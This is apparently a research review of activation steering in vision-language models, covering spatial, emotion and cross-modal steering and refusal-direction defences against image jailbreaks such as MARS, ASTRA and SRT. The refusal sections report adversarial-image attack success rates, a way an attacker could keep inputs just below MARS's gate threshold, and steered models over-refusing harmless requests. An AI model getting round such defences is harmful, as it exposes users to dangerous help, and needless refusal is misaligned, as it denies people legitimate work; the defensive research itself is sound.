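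With the best prompt, each PaliGemma2 model answered three fewer questions correctly, and Idefics3 answered three more. These differences are too small to show that prompting hurts, but prompting clearly didn't match the gains from steering on spatial questions. The test of prompting was fairly narrow, since every prompt was an instruction written by GPT-4o, such as one telling the model to pay close attention to relative positions.

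### Other datasets

Gan and colleagues then applied the same vectors to five other datasets, keeping the layers and strengths from CV-Bench. They used 25 to 50 questions from each dataset to choose between text tokens, image tokens and both. These are the results for mean shift:

| Dataset | Task | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | spatial | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
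| What'sUp-B | spatial | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK localization | spatial | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | counting | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | counting | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

Mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for sparse autoencoders, 3.9 for probes and 1.0 for the best prompt. Without CLEVR, mean shift's average gain would be about 4.5 points.

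The gain on CLEVR, about 154 more correct answers out of 450 for Idefics3, is far too large to be chance. The vector is the same for every picture and contains nothing about how many objects any of them shows, so that information must already have been in the model but was not being used. Gan and colleagues likewise suspect that the model had a latent ability to count that it wasn't applying to images.

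Steering may also have helped by changing the form of the model's answers rather than improving its vision. Unsteered Idefics3 did better on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, even though Super-CLEVR has more complex scenes, so something other than vision may have lowered its CLEVR score. If the problem was the form of its answers, a vector computed from number words could help by making the model more likely to reply with a plain number. Reading a sample of the unsteered answers would settle this quickly.

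The results on the two What'sUp datasets are also hard to reconcile with a general improvement in spatial vision. Both datasets show pairs of objects in simple arrangements, but the objects in the second are closer in size. Steering helped both PaliGemma2 models on the first dataset and hardly at all on the second, while Idefics3 showed the opposite pattern.

### Better vision or better use of the question

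Steering the question could help a model without changing how it represents the image. In Idefics3, as in LLaVA-1.5, question tokens can't alter the image tokens before them. Steering only Idefics3's text tokens still improved its score on the spatial questions by 6.7 points, nearly as much as steering both text and image tokens (7.3 points). Most likely, the steered question tokens drew more useful information from the same image tokens. PaliGemma2's results can't confirm this, because its image and prompt tokens attend to each other, so steering the question can also change the image tokens.

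This makes the best results on CV-Bench weak evidence on whether text and images share directions, because it is much less surprising for a vector taken from text to improve the processing of text than the processing of images. Some readers may still count the improvement as better visual understanding, since the final answer does reflect the picture more accurately.

The effect may not be specific to the concept either. On PaliGemma2-3B, the vector for attributes such as "red" also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that the vector helps the model identify the objects whose positions it must compare. Alternatively, any vector that points from filler words towards informative ones might help, or the vector might correct a preference for one of the answer options, as some steering does on POPE. Steering with random vectors of the same length and reporting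 how often the model chose each option would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Different directions with the same effect

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, measured both the similarity between text and image vectors and the effect of steering with them in the same models. They computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, once from short stories and once from images such as photographs of faces. For each vector, they subtracted the mean activation over all six emotions from the mean for one emotion, removed the main directions along which neutral examples vary, and scaled the result to length one.

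In Qwen3-VL-8B, the vectors from one set of stories had an average cosine of only 0.24 with those from RAF-DB, a collection of real faces, and 0.25 with those from AffectNet, another such collection. Xing and colleagues added each vector at all the image tokens of new face photographs, about two thirds of the way through the decoder. They asked how the person felt and measured the change in the log-probability of each emotion word:

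| Faces | Vector from | Added emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | stories | +6.07 | −1.37 |
| RAF-DB | faces | +5.34 | −1.55 |
| AffectNet | stories | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| AffectNet | faces | +4.96 | −1.43 |

An increase of 4.77 in log-probability multiplies a probability by about 118, enough to raise an emotion's probability from 0.1% to 12%. Random vectors of the same length changed the log-probabilities by at most 0.31 on average. InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

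Two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect because later layers respond to only a few of the directions in which an activation can move. Suppose the text vector is (1,2,0) and the image vector is (1,0,2). Their dot product is 1 and each has length $\sqrt{5}$, so their cosine is 0.2. If later layers detect emotion only from the first coordinate, the two vectors have the same effect on emotion. The other coordinates could represent the style of a story or the lighting of a photograph.

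The cosine of 0.24 between the text and image vectors is also about 15 times as large as that of a typical random pair. Qwen3-VL's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

Xing and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind. They aligned the emotion vectors from three VLMs, averaged them over all the stories and images, and took the subspace these averages span, which has at most five dimensions. They then split Qwen3-VL's face-derived vectors into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it. On AffectNet, the whole vector raised the added emotion by 4.96, the inside part by 5.14, and the outside part by only 0.68, so much of each vector has little effect on the emotion. Splitting the story-derived vectors the same way would complete the explanation.

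The effects may match partly because the steering was strong. Raising the steering strength fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, only tripled the effect of the face-derived vectors on AffectNet. When effects level off like this, a weaker vector can appear nearly as effective as a stronger one.

### Feelings of people outside the picture

Steering Qwen3-VL towards each emotion in turn lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions in RAF-DB faces from 98.2% to 52.7%. Xing and colleagues didn't intend the steering to improve accuracy, and a drop is expected because steering towards anger produces wrong answers when the person in the photograph isn't angry. But the steering changed only 2% of the model's answers about the person's gender.

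The average change in log-probability is also a poor guide to how often the answer changes. Steering towards disgust made "disgusted" the answer on 32 of 3,500 AffectNet images (under 1%), compared with 14% to 60% of images for the other five emotions.

The vectors also changed answers to questions that weren't about the face shown. Xing and colleagues kept the steering at the image tokens but asked how the assistant or someone absent from the picture felt. On AffectNet, the added emotion rose by 2.37 for the person shown, 1.61 for the assistant and 1.63 for the absent person. About two thirds of the effect remained when the question wasn't about anyone in the image. Steering image tokens evidently makes the emotion word more likely in general, as well as changing how the model represents those parts of the picture. The same may be true of the "red" vector, so a question about the colour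 of something outside the image would have been a useful control.

### Models that generate images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from text to images and from images to text in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They used three models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid) that generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 text pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 image pairs, each by editing one picture in two opposite ways. The vector is again a difference in means. They added it to the tokens the model was generating, so their results apply to the images and text a model generates, not to how it interprets a user's photograph.

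A language model judged whether each steered output showed more of the intended property than the unsteered one. Its verdicts agreed moderately well with those of people (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zeng and colleagues averaged the success rate over a range of strengths and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{success of the vector from the other modality}}{\text{success of the vector from the same modality}}$$

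A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the native one. These are the averages over models and layers:

| Concept | Text vector, image output | Image vector, text output |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
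| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A weak image vector raises the recovery ratio, so values above 1 don't mean that text vectors are better than image vectors in general. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors steered images with an average success rate of only about 0.43 in the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Zeng and colleagues also chose a separate range of strengths for each setting. When steering images, the ranges for text vectors extended 1.5 times as far as those for image vectors in UniAR and about three times as far in the other two models, so a recovery of 1 doesn't mean that the two kinds of vector work equally well at the same strength.

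The vectors for left and right failed to transfer in either direction, mostly because even the native vectors had at best moderate success, and only for images in UniAR. The method may be partly responsible. It averages the activations over all image tokens, which discards much of the information about where an object is, then adds the same vector at every position. Moving a cup from left to right would require different changes on the two sides of the picture.

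This failure is consistent with the spatial gains that Gan and colleagues found. Their vector represents the difference between words about position and other words, so it can draw the model's attention to position without favouring left or right. But the failure suggests that a single text-derived vector is a poor tool for correcting a model that confuses the two.

Transferred vectors can also bring unintended associations. A vector from formal and colloquial sentences changed the clothing and interiors in UniAR's images, and one from English and French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. The caption vectors had the same entanglement, but here the extra properties appear in images, so someone who checked the vector only on text would miss them.

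### Similar directions in separate regions

Text and images occupy separate regions of UniAR's activation space. In the middle layers, the average activation for happy images is more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Even so, the happy–sad direction computed from text has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the one computed from images.

A vector taken from text can steer a visual concept because subtraction cancels the shift between text and image activations. Suppose happy and sad sentences have activations (0,1) and (0,−1), while happy and sad images have (10,1) and (10,−1). The modality shift of 10 is much larger than the difference between happy and sad, but subtracting sad from happy gives (0,2) for both sentences and images. A large modality shift is therefore no reason to expect text-derived directions to fail on images, as long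 as the shift is about the same for both concepts being contrasted.

The cosine similarity between a concept's text and image vectors only loosely predicts how well they transfer. Across the three models, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38, though it reached 0.76 for text vectors used to steer images in UniAR. Vectors can still transfer when the cosine is near zero. In UniAR's middle layers, the near–far directions from text and images have a cosine of about zero, yet the text vector recovered 85% of the native effect on images and the image vector recovered 96% of the native effect on text. In Emu3.5, the cosines are close to zero for every concept except colour, and text vectors still steered its images.

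Higher cosine similarity between steering vectors doesn't guarantee a stronger effect. Xing and colleagues added face-derived vectors from InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL. A transformation fitted to neutral faces raised the vectors' cosine similarity with Qwen3-VL's own from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered their effect from 4.83 to 4.46. A text-derived direction's similarity to an image-derived one is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on images. Finding out requires adding it at the image tokens and checking the answers.

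## Refusal directions taken from text, applied to images and video

Text-derived directions can change what a VLM reports about colours or emotions in an image, but it is less clear that they can restore refusal. Wang and colleagues rejected them for ASTRA, arguing that text and images give mismatched vectors.

Their own results are kinder to text than that. They computed a refusal vector from text and tested it against the same adversarial images as ASTRA. The table gives attack success rates for two kinds of attacker, one who could change each pixel value by at most 64 out of 255 and one who had no limit:

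| Model | Attacker | No defence | Refusal vector from text | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | limited | 49.09% | 17.27% | 15.46% |
| MiniGPT-4 | unlimited | 53.64% | 16.36% | 9.09% |
| Qwen2-VL | limited | 71.82% | 21.82% | 18.18% |
| Qwen2-VL | unlimited | 76.36% | 52.73% | 15.45% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | limited | 55.45% | 20.00% | 13.64% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | unlimited | 53.64% | 19.09% | 12.43% |

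Against the limited attacker, only two to seven more of the 110 requests succeeded with the text vector than with ASTRA. Even with no limit, the text vector stopped most of the attacks on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 that would otherwise have succeeded. The strongest evidence that text is inadequate comes from Qwen2-VL, where 58 requests still succeeded under unlimited attack, compared with 17 for ASTRA. ASTRA also led there by more than 20 points when the perturbations were smaller than those in the table. A second text vector, computed from templates for jailbreaking text-only models, did much worse and left Qwen2-VL's attack success rate at 74.55%.

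Wang and colleagues also object that a refusal vector makes a model refuse all kinds of requests more often. That problem comes from steering without a gate, whether the vector was derived from text or images. ASTRA uses both a gate and an image-derived direction, while the text vectors seem to have been applied without a gate, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the gate and the direction. Testing the text vector with ASTRA's gate would have separated them. The paper also doesn't report how often the text vector made the models refuse harmless requests.

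### Where images fall along a text direction

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, did put a text-derived refusal direction behind a gate. Their method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), needs no harmful images. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions as text, then kept the harmful requests it refused and the ordinary ones it answered. The two groups' mean activations at the last input token give a refusal direction of length one:

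$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}}{\|\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}\|}$$

They began with a simpler rule than the final method:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d \qquad\text{so}\qquad h' \cdot \hat d = (1+\alpha)\,(h \cdot \hat d)$$

At a strength of 1, this doubles the activation's refusal coordinate (its position along $\hat d$), which moves the activation further towards refusal if the coordinate is positive and further towards acceptance if it is negative.

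To test the rule, they asked three VLMs to caption images from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of harmless and harmful images. At most layers, the steered models refused the harmful images more often than the harmless ones, so the text direction responds to harm in images. But the models also refused many harmless images. When steered at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the harmless images.

D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to the images as such. The activations for harmless and harmful images both pointed strongly along the refusal direction, so the rule pushed both towards refusal. Their remedy is a reference mean like ASTRA's, but from images that show nothing in particular. They run the model on 128 randomly coloured images and subtract the mean activation:

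$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

After this centring, harmful images had a clearly higher cosine with the refusal direction than harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that centring recovers safety information that was missing from the original activations. It can't do that, because subtracting the same vector from both groups leaves the distance between them unchanged:

$$(h_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{neu}}) \cdot \hat d - (h_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{neu}}) \cdot \hat d = h_{\text{harmful}} \cdot \hat d - h_{\text{harmless}} \cdot \hat d$$

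The gap in cosine similarity between the two groups can still grow, as it does with ASTRA's reference mean. The model's activations already separated the groups along the direction, but zero was the wrong threshold.

Guo and colleagues provide separate evidence that text and images share a refusal direction. They computed one direction for each input format on three models and found that the directions were highly similar, especially at the last layer. The similarity at the last layer is weak evidence, though, because activations there mostly determine the next word, and a refusal tends to start with the same few words whether the request was text or an image.

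### What centring and the gate do

MARS uses the centred activation in a projection gate:

$$s = \max(0,\ h_c \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

The gate opens when $h_c \cdot \hat d$ is positive, which is the same as

$$h \cdot \hat d > \mu_{\text{neu}} \cdot \hat d$$

Centring moves the gate's threshold from zero to the refusal coordinate of an average coloured image. The steering direction stays the same, and MARS adds its correction to the original, uncentred activation.

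If coloured images have a positive coordinate, centring raises the threshold and fewer inputs pass it. Refusals of harmful and harmless images should then both fall. That is what happened on four of the five models D'Incà and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the share of harmful images refused, then the share of harmless ones:

| Model | No steering | MARS without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
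| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% / 0.1% | 26.4% / 4.0% | 43.3% / 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% / 0.1% | 97.1% / 99.2% | 68.1% / 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% / 0.5% | 72.8% / 63.9% | 70.4% / 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% / 0.1% | 97.9% / 14.8% | 78.5% / 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% / 0.1% | 66.4% / 5.3% | 51.1% / 0.6% |

Molmo2 needs the higher threshold most, since without it the model refuses nearly every image. Gemma 3 is the exception because centring made it refuse more harmful images and fewer harmless ones, which a new threshold alone can't do. But MARS also uses the mean of the coloured images when it chooses a layer, so the versions with and without centring may have steered Gemma 3 at different layers.

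Eight coloured images were enough to estimate the mean. With them, Qwen3-VL refused 77.8% of the harmful images and 2.0% of the harmless ones, almost the same rates as with 128.

### The length of the step

Once the gate is open, MARS sets the strength from the distance between the activation and the nearer of the two text centroids, the mean activations for accepted and refused text:

$$r = \min\big(\|h_c - \mu_{\text{acc}}\|,\ \|h_c - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|\big) \qquad h' = h + \frac{r}{\|s\| + \epsilon}\,s$$

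The centroids here are centred too, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since $s$ points along $\hat d$ and the formula divides by its length, the result is simply

$$h' \approx h + r\,\hat d$$

The step length is therefore the distance to the nearest text centroid. It doesn't depend directly on how far the activation has passed the threshold.

Suppose $\hat d$ is (1,0), the accepted centroid is (−4,0) and the refused one is (4,0). A centred activation of (1,4) is 5 from the refused centroid, so MARS moves it by 5 along $\hat d$, to (6,4). An activation of (0.1,4), which barely passes the threshold, moves by about 5.6, while one at (−0.1,4) doesn't move. The gate therefore gives an input close to the threshold either no correction or a full one.

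D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius $r$ around the activation a trust region, because a step inside it should stay among activations like those in the text data. In the example, however, the step goes past the refused centroid's coordinate of 4. Most of the distance comes from the second coordinate, which could represent the difference between images and text. A larger modality shift thus produces a larger push, even when the shift is unrelated to harm.

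The same arithmetic explains why removing the gate hardly changed how often the models refused harmless images but lowered InternVL3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 36.5% to 34.6%. Without the gate, steering moves an activation below the threshold by a step of length $r$ away from refusal. The model still answers, but the step has changed an activation that needed no correction.

MARS applies the correction at one layer, to all the input tokens and the first generated token. To choose the layer, it adds up three scores, each rescaled across layers:

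- how closely the direction agrees with one computed from other text
- how accurately the two centroids classify new harmful and harmless text
- how far harmless text lies on the accepted side of the midpoint

Layer selection doesn't use harmful images either, but it greatly affects the results. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer instead, Gemma 3 refused only 0.8% of the harmful images, fewer than with no steering, and InternVL3.5's MMMU-Pro score halved to 18.0%.

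### Captions, jailbreaks and video

The result for Qwen3-VL is the most impressive of the five. Its refusal rate when asked to caption images rose from 14.2% to 78.5% for harmful images, but only from 0.1% to 2.2% for harmless ones. SASA, a defence that learns a safety classifier from multimodal data, reached a refusal rate of only 20.1% on the same harmful images.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse these requests, however. A content moderator or a blind user may have good reason to want a description of a violent picture. Image jailbreaks are a more useful test, because when they succeed the model gives instructions for doing harm.

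D'Incà and colleagues tested the models on HADES, a set of harmful images that contain text and are paired with harmful requests. Recent models mostly resisted the original requests, so they replaced those requests with a neutral prompt that asks how to perform the activity in the image. This lowered Molmo2's refusal rate from 89.4% to 17.2%. They also tested the models on harmful videos from Video-SafetyBench, using harmless-looking prompts. In one example, the user asks how to hide the marks on a child's arm. Molmo2 suggests long sleeves and make-up when unsteered, but refuses with MARS.

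The first two result columns give refusal rates. MMMU, in the last, is a set of college-level questions with images.

| Model | HADES | Harmful videos | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.9% → 59.2% | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 | 17.2% → 95.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 16.7% → 88.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.0% → 98.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
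| Qwen3.5 | 65.3% → 99.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower figures for Molmo2 with MARS, 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on video.)

These are large gains for a direction derived from about 200 text prompts. The video results are especially striking because MARS used no video in its preparation. The exception is InternVL3.5, which still answered 88% of the requests about harmful videos.

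But neither test includes harmless inputs, so they can't detect over-refusal. On HADES, the obvious control would be the same neutral prompt with an image that shows how to bake bread. The harmless ViSU images can't replace this control, because their prompt asks for a caption and the gate may respond differently to a request for instructions.

The scoring also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of the HADES requests, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. Some of these may be classifier errors, but others could be answers that apologise and then comply.

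MARS leaves MMMU accuracy almost unchanged on four models, probably because the gate rarely opens on such questions. But on Qwen3.5 accuracy falls from 50.8% to 38.2%, and on the harder MMMU-Pro it falls from 35.6% to 24.5%. If refusals explain the drop, Qwen3.5 must refuse about a quarter of the MMMU questions it would otherwise get right, which is more than the modest over-refusal D'Incà and colleagues describe. The drop was not predictable from the caption test, where Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the harmless images.

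AdaSteer, an earlier method designed for text-only models, may be the better choice for Qwen3.5. It raised the refusal rate to 92.4% on HADES and 67.8% on video, and MMMU accuracy rose slightly to 52.0%. However, it hardly helped with harmful captions, and on Gemma 3 it lowered the refusal rate on HADES.

When a model rarely refuses text requests, MARS has fewer activations from which to compute the refused centroid. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests, so its centroid came from 33 activations. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on harmful ViSU images, from near zero in both cases.

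This evidence weakens the general claim that text-derived directions are inadequate for images, but it doesn't refute what Wang and colleagues found on Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues studied images optimised to make the model comply, which D'Incà and colleagues did not test. An attacker who knew about MARS could also optimise an image to keep the refusal coordinate just below the threshold, where MARS does nothing.

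### Do images look harmful or harmless?

MARS and ShiftDC rest on opposite accounts of what an image does. D'Incà and colleagues found that images in general align with refusal, which makes a steered model refuse too much. Zou and colleagues found that images move activations towards harmless text, which makes a model refuse too little. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

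| | ShiftDC | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Models analysed | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |
| Task | requests that refer to an image | captioning |
| Text direction | harmful against harmless requests | refused against accepted requests |
| Reference point | the same request with a caption instead of the image | zero, then the mean of coloured images |
| Measure | cosine of the shift with the direction, and a classifier trained on text | cosine of the activation with the direction |

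Both findings could be correct and differ only because they use different reference points. Suppose accepted text has an average refusal coordinate of 4 and refused text an average of 10. A harmful request has a coordinate of 10 with a caption and 6 with the image. Measured from zero, the image request points towards refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues found. Measured from its captioned version, it has moved 4 units towards acceptance, as Zou and colleagues found. It is also below 7, the midpoint between the two text averages, so a classifier trained on text would probably classify it as harmless.

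The positive coordinate also doesn't seem to mean that the models treat harmless images as requests to refuse, since without steering none of the five models refused more than 0.5% of them. The over-refusal came from a rule that treated every coordinate above zero as a sign of harm.

Still, the reference point may not explain everything, because images may have opposite effects in different models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same kind of irrelevant image made four commercial models refuse more but lowered Pixtral-12B's refusal rate by 33 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models behind MARS, refused more, although it is an open model like Pixtral and the researchers ran both in the same way. A single explanation therefore seems unlikely to fit all VLMs.

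*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares activations directly. In all 15 configurations it covers, the text-only refusal direction had a positive cosine with the shift caused by adding an image. Taken at face value, this favours MARS's account, though a consistent sign doesn't show that the effect is large. The audit puts the chance of 15 positive signs at about 0.003% if positive and negative signs were equally likely, but that assumes the configurations are independent, and related models may well share a sign.

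To settle the question, researchers could measure both effects on one scale:

$$p(h) = \frac{(h - \mu_{\text{acc}}) \cdot \hat d}{(\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{acc}}) \cdot \hat d}$$

$p$ is 0 for average accepted text and 1 for average refused text. In the example, the captioned request scores 1 and the image request scores one third. The experiment would present each harmful or harmless request as text alone, with a caption, with a coloured image and with the real image. It should include LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, so that each account is tested on a model used to support the other. If adding a coloured image raises $p$, images push that model towards refusal, whereas a drop in $p$ means they push it towards acceptance.

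A second step would test whether the shift affects answers by changing each image request's $p$ to that of its text version, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and counting refusals. The model should refuse more harmful requests if Zou and colleagues are right about it, and fewer if the image had been pushing it towards refusal.

### Harm that needs both the image and the text

MARS strengthens a lean towards refusal that the activation must already have. It may not have one when the text is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only together with the image. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this cross-modal safety drift. In one of their examples, the user asks how to get a message across clearly in a high-pressure situation, and the image shows a woman pointing a gun at a man.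 In others, the image is harmless too. For instance, a user asks for a slogan for a challenge to eat everything in the picture within 24 hours, and the picture shows an enormous number of burgers.

In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests that expressed the danger in words, but to 53.3% when the danger was in the image. Xiao and colleagues then read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but did not account for what it implied. For instance, it identified a "mechanical item" as a pistol, then gave advice on swapping its parts. Those cases are more promising for steering because the model has already recognised what the image shows.

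Attention measurements fit this explanation only loosely. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while image tokens with harmful content received 2.98% of the attention to the image. But an image usually has hundreds of tokens and a short request has a few dozen, so we would expect each part of an image to receive a smaller share.

Their method, SRT (safety-awareness representation transfer), starts from a difference in means:

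$$v_0 = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful text}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{risky combination}})$$

The first group contains openly harmful requests that the model refuses, and the second contains combinations of image and text that it answers when it should refuse. Because the second group includes images, the direction is not strictly text-derived, but steering with it still tests whether the activations that accompany refusals of harmful text can produce refusals elsewhere.

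Xiao and colleagues choose the layer where adding the vector raises the probability of refusal much more on risky combinations than on ordinary image questions. In Qwen3-VL this is around layer 16, a few layers before those where adding the vector most directly triggers refusal. They suggest that vectors from these earlier layers make the model more sensitive to risk, while those from later layers only make it refuse.

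Training then adjusts the vector with the model's weights fixed:

$$L(v) = \lambda_1\,[C_{\text{risky}}(v_0) - C_{\text{risky}}(v)]_+ + \lambda_2\,C_{\text{harmless}}(v) + \lambda_3\,[R_{\text{risky}}(v_0) - R_{\text{risky}}(v)]_+ + \lambda_4\,D_{\text{harmless}}(v)$$

$C$ is how much the vector changes activations at a later layer, $R$ measures the tendency to refuse, and $D$ is how much the vector changes the model's word probabilities. The brackets $[\ ]_+$ turn negative values into zero, and each term is an average over inputs. The first and third terms penalise the new vector if it affects risky inputs less than the original vector does. The other two penalise any effect on harmless inputs. SRT has no gate, so it relies on this training to protect ordinary requests.

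These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, as the share of requests that received an unsafe answer:

| Test | Text | Image | No steering | ShiftDC | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | safe | safe | 46.7% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| HoliSafe | safe | safe | 56.7% | 86.5% | 19.4% |
| VLSBench | safe | unsafe | 34.1% | 35.1% | 1.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | safe | unsafe | 43.1% | 47.7% | 23.1% |
| FigStep | safe | unsafe | 28.6% | 22.8% | 8.2% |
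| HoliSafe | safe | unsafe | 92.5% | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| HoliSafe | unsafe | safe | 33.3% | 42.2% | 8.0% |
| HoliSafe | unsafe | unsafe | 27.1% | 36.8% | 5.9% |

SRT had the lowest rate on every test, but almost two thirds of the HoliSafe requests that paired safe text with unsafe images still weren't refused. ShiftDC made Qwen3-VL less safe on five of the eight tests. Images may make this model more likely to refuse, and ShiftDC may remove that effect. Or the captions may have left out the danger, although this explanation is weaker where the text itself was unsafe. ShiftDC also raised the rate for unsafe text on the other three models in the comparison.

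The VLSBench score overstates SRT's performance, since 300 examples from that benchmark served as its harmful training set. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SIUO instead, the unsafe rate on VLSBench was 3.2%, still far below the unsteered 34.1%, so the vector does carry over to other kinds of risk. Most of the reduction came from the simple difference in means, which lowered the rate to 3.9% on VLSBench and 25.1% on SIUO before any training. Training mattered more on Gemma 3 12B, where the untrained vector gave even fewer unsafe answers than SRT on these tests but lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0, compared with 62.3 for the trained vector.

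MM-Vet is a poor test of side effects here, though, because all 217 harmless training examples that Xiao and colleagues used came from it. MME is a better test, and Qwen3-VL's score on it went from 2,390 to 2,389. On SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so SRT doesn't work only by refusing.

None of these tests measures over-refusal on harmless requests with alarming images, where an ungated vector is most likely to cause it. In the pistol example, the model with SRT refuses to help swap parts and says that it can't advise on disassembling a weapon even for maintenance, so it would probably also refuse a licensed owner who wants to clean a pistol.

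## Comparison with prompting and contrastive decoding

An operator can try to make a VLM hallucinate less or refuse more without altering its activations. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the prompt, and another is to change how the model chooses each word from its scores. Papers on steering against hallucination often compare their method with VCD and OPERA, two techniques of the second kind. Outperforming these techniques means little if they don't work, and later experiments have cast serious doubt on whether VCD does.

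### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Contrastive decoding compares each word's score under the real input with its score under a degraded one, and VCD degrades the image by adding noise. The idea is that a model that can hardly see the image falls back on what it learned from text. In one example, the photograph shows a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less likely, and the model favours "yellow" and "green". Words that stay likely without a clear image are probably guesses, so VCD marks them down:

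$$s(y) = (1+a)\,z_{\text{clear}}(y) - a\,z_{\text{noisy}}(y)$$

Here $z$ is the model's score for the token $y$, and $a$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose "frisbee" scores 2.2 with the clear image and 2.1 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 2.0 and 0.5. Without VCD, "frisbee" scores higher. With $a$ = 1, "dog" gets 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 and "frisbee" gets 2 × 2.2 − 2.1 = 2.3, so "dog" now scores higher.

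The subtraction can also give a high score to an implausible token. If "xylophone" scores −1.0 with the clear image and −9.0 with the distorted one, it ends up with 7.0, although the model gives it a low probability with either image. VCD therefore applies a plausibility cut-off, which discards every token whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. The cut-off removes "xylophone", which is only 4% as likely as "frisbee", and keeps "dog", which is 82% as likely.

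VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO portion of POPE from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random split and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. The baseline was direct sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Even in the original paper, precision and recall on the adversarial split show that two of the three models hallucinated more with VCD. LLaVA-1.5 confirmed 22% of the absent objects, up from 15%, though it also confirmed more of the present ones (83%, up from 73%). Qwen-VL confirmed 14% of the absent objects, up from 8%. Only InstructBLIP confirmed fewer of them (20%, down from 27%).

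### OPERA

In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) look for the cause of hallucination in the model's attention to its own text. While a model writes a caption, several tokens in a row often attend strongly to one earlier token with little meaning, such as a full stop. Huang and colleagues think that this earlier token summarises the text so far, and that the model then relies on the summary and neglects the image. After describing a road, for example, the model might mention cars that aren't there. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of such a pattern.

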